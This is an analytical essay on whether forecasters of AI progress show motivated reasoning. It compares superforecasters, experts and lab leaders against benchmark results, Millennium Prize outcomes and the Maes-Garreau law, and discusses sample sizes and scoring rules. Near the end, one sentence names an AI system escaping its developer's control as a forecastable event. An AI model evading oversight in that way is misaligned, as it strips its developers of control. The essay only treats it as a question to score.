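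Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Motivated reasoning can't affect these rules' forecasts, so they are a useful baseline. If a group's errors favor its interests more than a trend line's errors do, the trend alone can't explain them.

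The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. That counts equally against the idea that worried people judge evidence poorly and the idea that calm people do. But accuracy doesn't show whether someone's forecasts tended to be too high or too low. A better test would compare each participant's signed error on the AI questions with their estimate of extinction risk. If fear, or having something to gain from alarm, inflates people's expectations of AI, the most worried participants should have been the least likely to underestimate its progress. The same result could mean that they understood AI better, so the test works only if some of them overestimated its progress.

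Errors that persist after feedback suggest motivated reasoning more strongly than errors that fade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of AI test scores that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. The first forecasts from both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Their continued underestimation could reflect a reluctance to give up a favored method, though people who don't work with AI may just learn about it more slowly.

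Forecasters underestimate AI's performance on some tests and predict it accurately on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results on several tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, close to the best model's score of 40.7%. Forecasts were 12.6 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

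### A question that touched superforecasters' own interests

In a Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters have an obvious stake in this question, and if they were protecting their status, they should have given the latest date rather than the earliest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes these results. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and so has an interest in their reputation, but the dates come from the institute.

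Even the 2028 date may be too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a separate contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

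Superforecasters, the group with the most to lose, therefore seem to have made the smallest error. They also know the most about forecasting, so good information may have outweighed a motive. Still, this result is more informative about motivated reasoning than their general caution about AI, because here the evidence went against their interest.

### The panel's forecasts since 2025

Few questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have closed, but AI has already reached some of the levels the panel forecast. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey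 closed.

This test had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 points. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, luck alone could easily move a model's score by 12 points, so the experts' forecast was too low, but the size of their error is uncertain.

The panel also forecast the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, which METR measures by how many hours the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast, and other models had more than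 seven months left to exceed the other two.

Motive does not explain such cautious forecasts well. Groups with quite different stakes gave similar forecasts on METR's measure, and within three weeks a single model had passed the public's forecast and come close to those of the other two groups. The groups may have shared an assumption, such as that recent progress would slow. Lab employees could still differ from the rest, and the institute could check this by scoring them separately as more questions close.

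A misread question can also create an apparent error. The panel's 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 was the share of panelists that experts expected to choose that scenario in December 2030, but the institute at first presented it as a 23% chance. The figure is not a probability, because someone who is barely confident that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is certain of it.

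Suppose 70% of panelists choose "rapid" in 2030. A forecast of 23% of the vote would be 47 points too low. A critic who read the 23% as the probability of the "rapid" scenario, and counted the majority's choice as the outcome, would record an error of 77 points. Panelists also decide the outcome, so anyone who wants to look right can vote for the scenario they predicted. The panel's question about AGI has the same weakness because its answer depends on whether most panelists agree that AGI exists.

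### The Riemann hypothesis and the fine print

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert on its panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

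AI needed about a year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

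Judged as a forecast of what AI could do, the 10% for 2027 has a signed error of −0.90 and a Brier score of 0.81. But the panel's question followed the Clay Institute's rules. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution must appear in a suitable publication, remain published for at least two years and win general acceptance. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) adds that the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof, so computer checking alone is not enough. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly close as "no", which would give the same 10% a signed error of +0.10 and an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

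Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, noticed the two-year rule and gave a probability of only 2% for 2027. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median, so the low forecast for 2027 did not reflect skepticism about AI. Other panelists gave low probabilities because they thought AI lacked the creativity for such problems. A scorer can distinguish forecasters who misjudged AI from those who noticed the rule only by reading the written reasons that the panel collects.

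The phrase "substantially assist" could also cause trouble. Under the panel's rules, five mathematicians would have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Williams notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already drafted a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. If it holds up, some mathematicians may doubt that this problem needed AI.

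People also misjudged plainer questions. According to Williams, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Both forecasts can be explained without assuming a motive. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of past predictions about AI, had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that depends on insight, the timing of which is much harder to predict than that of steady work.

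### Lab leaders and skeptics by the same rules

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five public predictions as settled by September, one as a hit and four as misses. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton made the four that missed, each while working for an AI developer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns about AI, made the one that hit. On this tally, people with a commercial interest in AI appear to exaggerate.

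The original statements are much less clear. The table applies the same two readings to predictions by lab leaders and skeptics. The strict reading resolves every doubt against the speaker, and the generous reading in the speaker's favor.

| Speaker | Prediction | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Miss: not true of the world's code | Roughly right for Anthropic's own code, by Amodei's later account |
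| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Miss: little measurable change in output | Hit: some companies relied on coding agents, and Altman said only "may" |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | It is increasingly likely that AI will surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Miss | Unsettled: no probability given |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | Google DeepMind is close to solving a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half | Miss: OpenAI did it, after 20 months | Nearly right about AI, and two months early |
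| Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, January 2025 | Agents will be far from reliable in 2025, except perhaps in narrow uses | Miss: coding is not a narrow use | Hit: agents often failed at other work |
| The Clay Institute's president, June 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems | Miss: AI solved one 15 months later | Unsettled: no date given |

All six predictions are misses if read strictly, but none is a clear miss if read generously. A critic who reads opponents strictly and allies generously could therefore get almost any result.

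Vague words also make it hard to tell how wrong a forecast was. If Musk's "increasingly likely" meant 60%, the signed error is +0.60 and the Brier score is 0.36. If it meant 95%, they are +0.95 and 0.90. The same problem affects Yudkowsky's hit. In a public exchange with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, while Christiano gave 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but still thought it probably wouldn't happen. The ledger counts his forecast as a hit and Altman's "may" as a miss, although both said only that something was possible.

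The ledger's grading method can also change the claim being tested. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger tests this using the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

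Even the direction of these errors is weak evidence of motivated reasoning by itself. A prediction that AI will do something by a certain date can fail only by being too optimistic about AI, and a prediction that it won't can fail only by being too pessimistic. Lab leaders mostly make the first kind, so their errors would be mostly optimistic even if they had no stake in AI. The results also depend on when the predictions are scored. Before a deadline, an enthusiast can be proved right or a skeptic wrong if AI reaches the milestone early, but an enthusiast can't yet be proved wrong or a skeptic right. The ledger still lists as pending Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away and Hassabis's range of five to ten years.

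A fair tally needs a rule for choosing predictions, such as including every dated claim about AI in a year of each person's interviews. The ledger instead contains the "loudest" ones, which are likely to be extreme. Once the predictions are chosen, people who don't know who made them should write down what outcome would make each one correct, and use a fixed table to turn words like "may" into probabilities.

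Even then, a public claim is not a forecast made under incentives for accuracy. The panel could supply those incentives by letting lab leaders and skeptics answer its questions confidentially and compete for its prizes. Answers much more moderate than their speeches would suggest strategic communication. If the answers matched the speeches and still leaned toward the speaker's interest when the questions closed, motivated reasoning would be more likely.

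### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

The Maes-Garreau law, a popular theory about motives, is specific enough to be proved wrong. It holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit from them. Someone who hopes that AI will save them from death has an obvious reason to believe it will arrive in time.

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of predictions going back to 1950 to test whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die and compare that with the predicted date. Only 12 (22%) of the dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is unremarkable, since about nine would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and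 after the expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compares people's ages with their predicted wait for AI in a later version of the data. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would predict a much shorter wait, and the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.017. AI Impacts treats this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly affect such predictions, but notes that the Maes-Garreau law may work better for technologies that would directly prevent death, such as copying a mind into a computer. In an informal survey, the researcher Pattie Maes reportedly found that people expected this at about the time they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

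Another theory fit the data better. It holds that people predict AI in about 20 years because this makes their work seem relevant, and they won't be embarrassed if it's wrong until late in their career. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. But so did 39% of 33 non-expert predictions, which seemed to count against a career motive, since most non-experts have no career in AI to protect.

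That comparison rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else.

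The corrected figures fit a career motive better, because AGI researchers gain the most from predicting a date near enough to attract funding but too far off to be refuted soon. The figures also fit a selection effect, since people who expect AGI within decades are more likely to work on it. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, so neither explanation has much support. AI Impacts suggests also testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, while people who fear AI and expect it soon would be evidence against wishful thinking.

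### How many settled questions would be enough

The biases that experiments lead one to expect are small compared with the randomness of outcomes. Suppose, as the experiments suggested, that opposing stakes make one group's odds between 1.5 and 4 times the other's, and that each group accounts for half of the gap. On questions where an unbiased person would say 30%, a group with a stake in high numbers would say about 34% at the lower end of that range and 46% at the upper end. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a lean, an investigator would need roughly

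(2.8 × 0.46 / 0.16)² ≈ 65 independent questions

for the larger bias, and more than 800 for the smaller one. The tournament has settled 38 so far, and most of them were not about AI.

AI questions are also far from independent, because one better model can raise scores on many tests at once. If outcomes have an average correlation of 0.5, 20 questions provide only as much information as about two independent ones (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). Adding more tests from the same year would hardly help. The investigator would need questions from different years and on different subjects, such as electricity use, accidents, jobs and laws.

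EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but in some important areas they consistently erred in one direction. That is enough data to measure such a bias precisely. To link it to motives, researchers would also need to know what each forecaster had at stake.

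Signed errors can't show whether forecasts of catastrophe are biased, however much data is collected. If humanity survives, everyone who gave extinction a probability above zero will have a positive signed error, and the most worried will have the largest, so they would look biased even if their estimates had been right. Forecasts of smaller events can be scored instead, such as an AI system causing a set number of deaths or escaping its developer's control for a month, but only if both sides agree beforehand that these events bear on the larger risk.

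The tournament's next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Bostrom, who decides the outcome, also has a stake in it because he wrote *Superintelligence*, an influential 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI.
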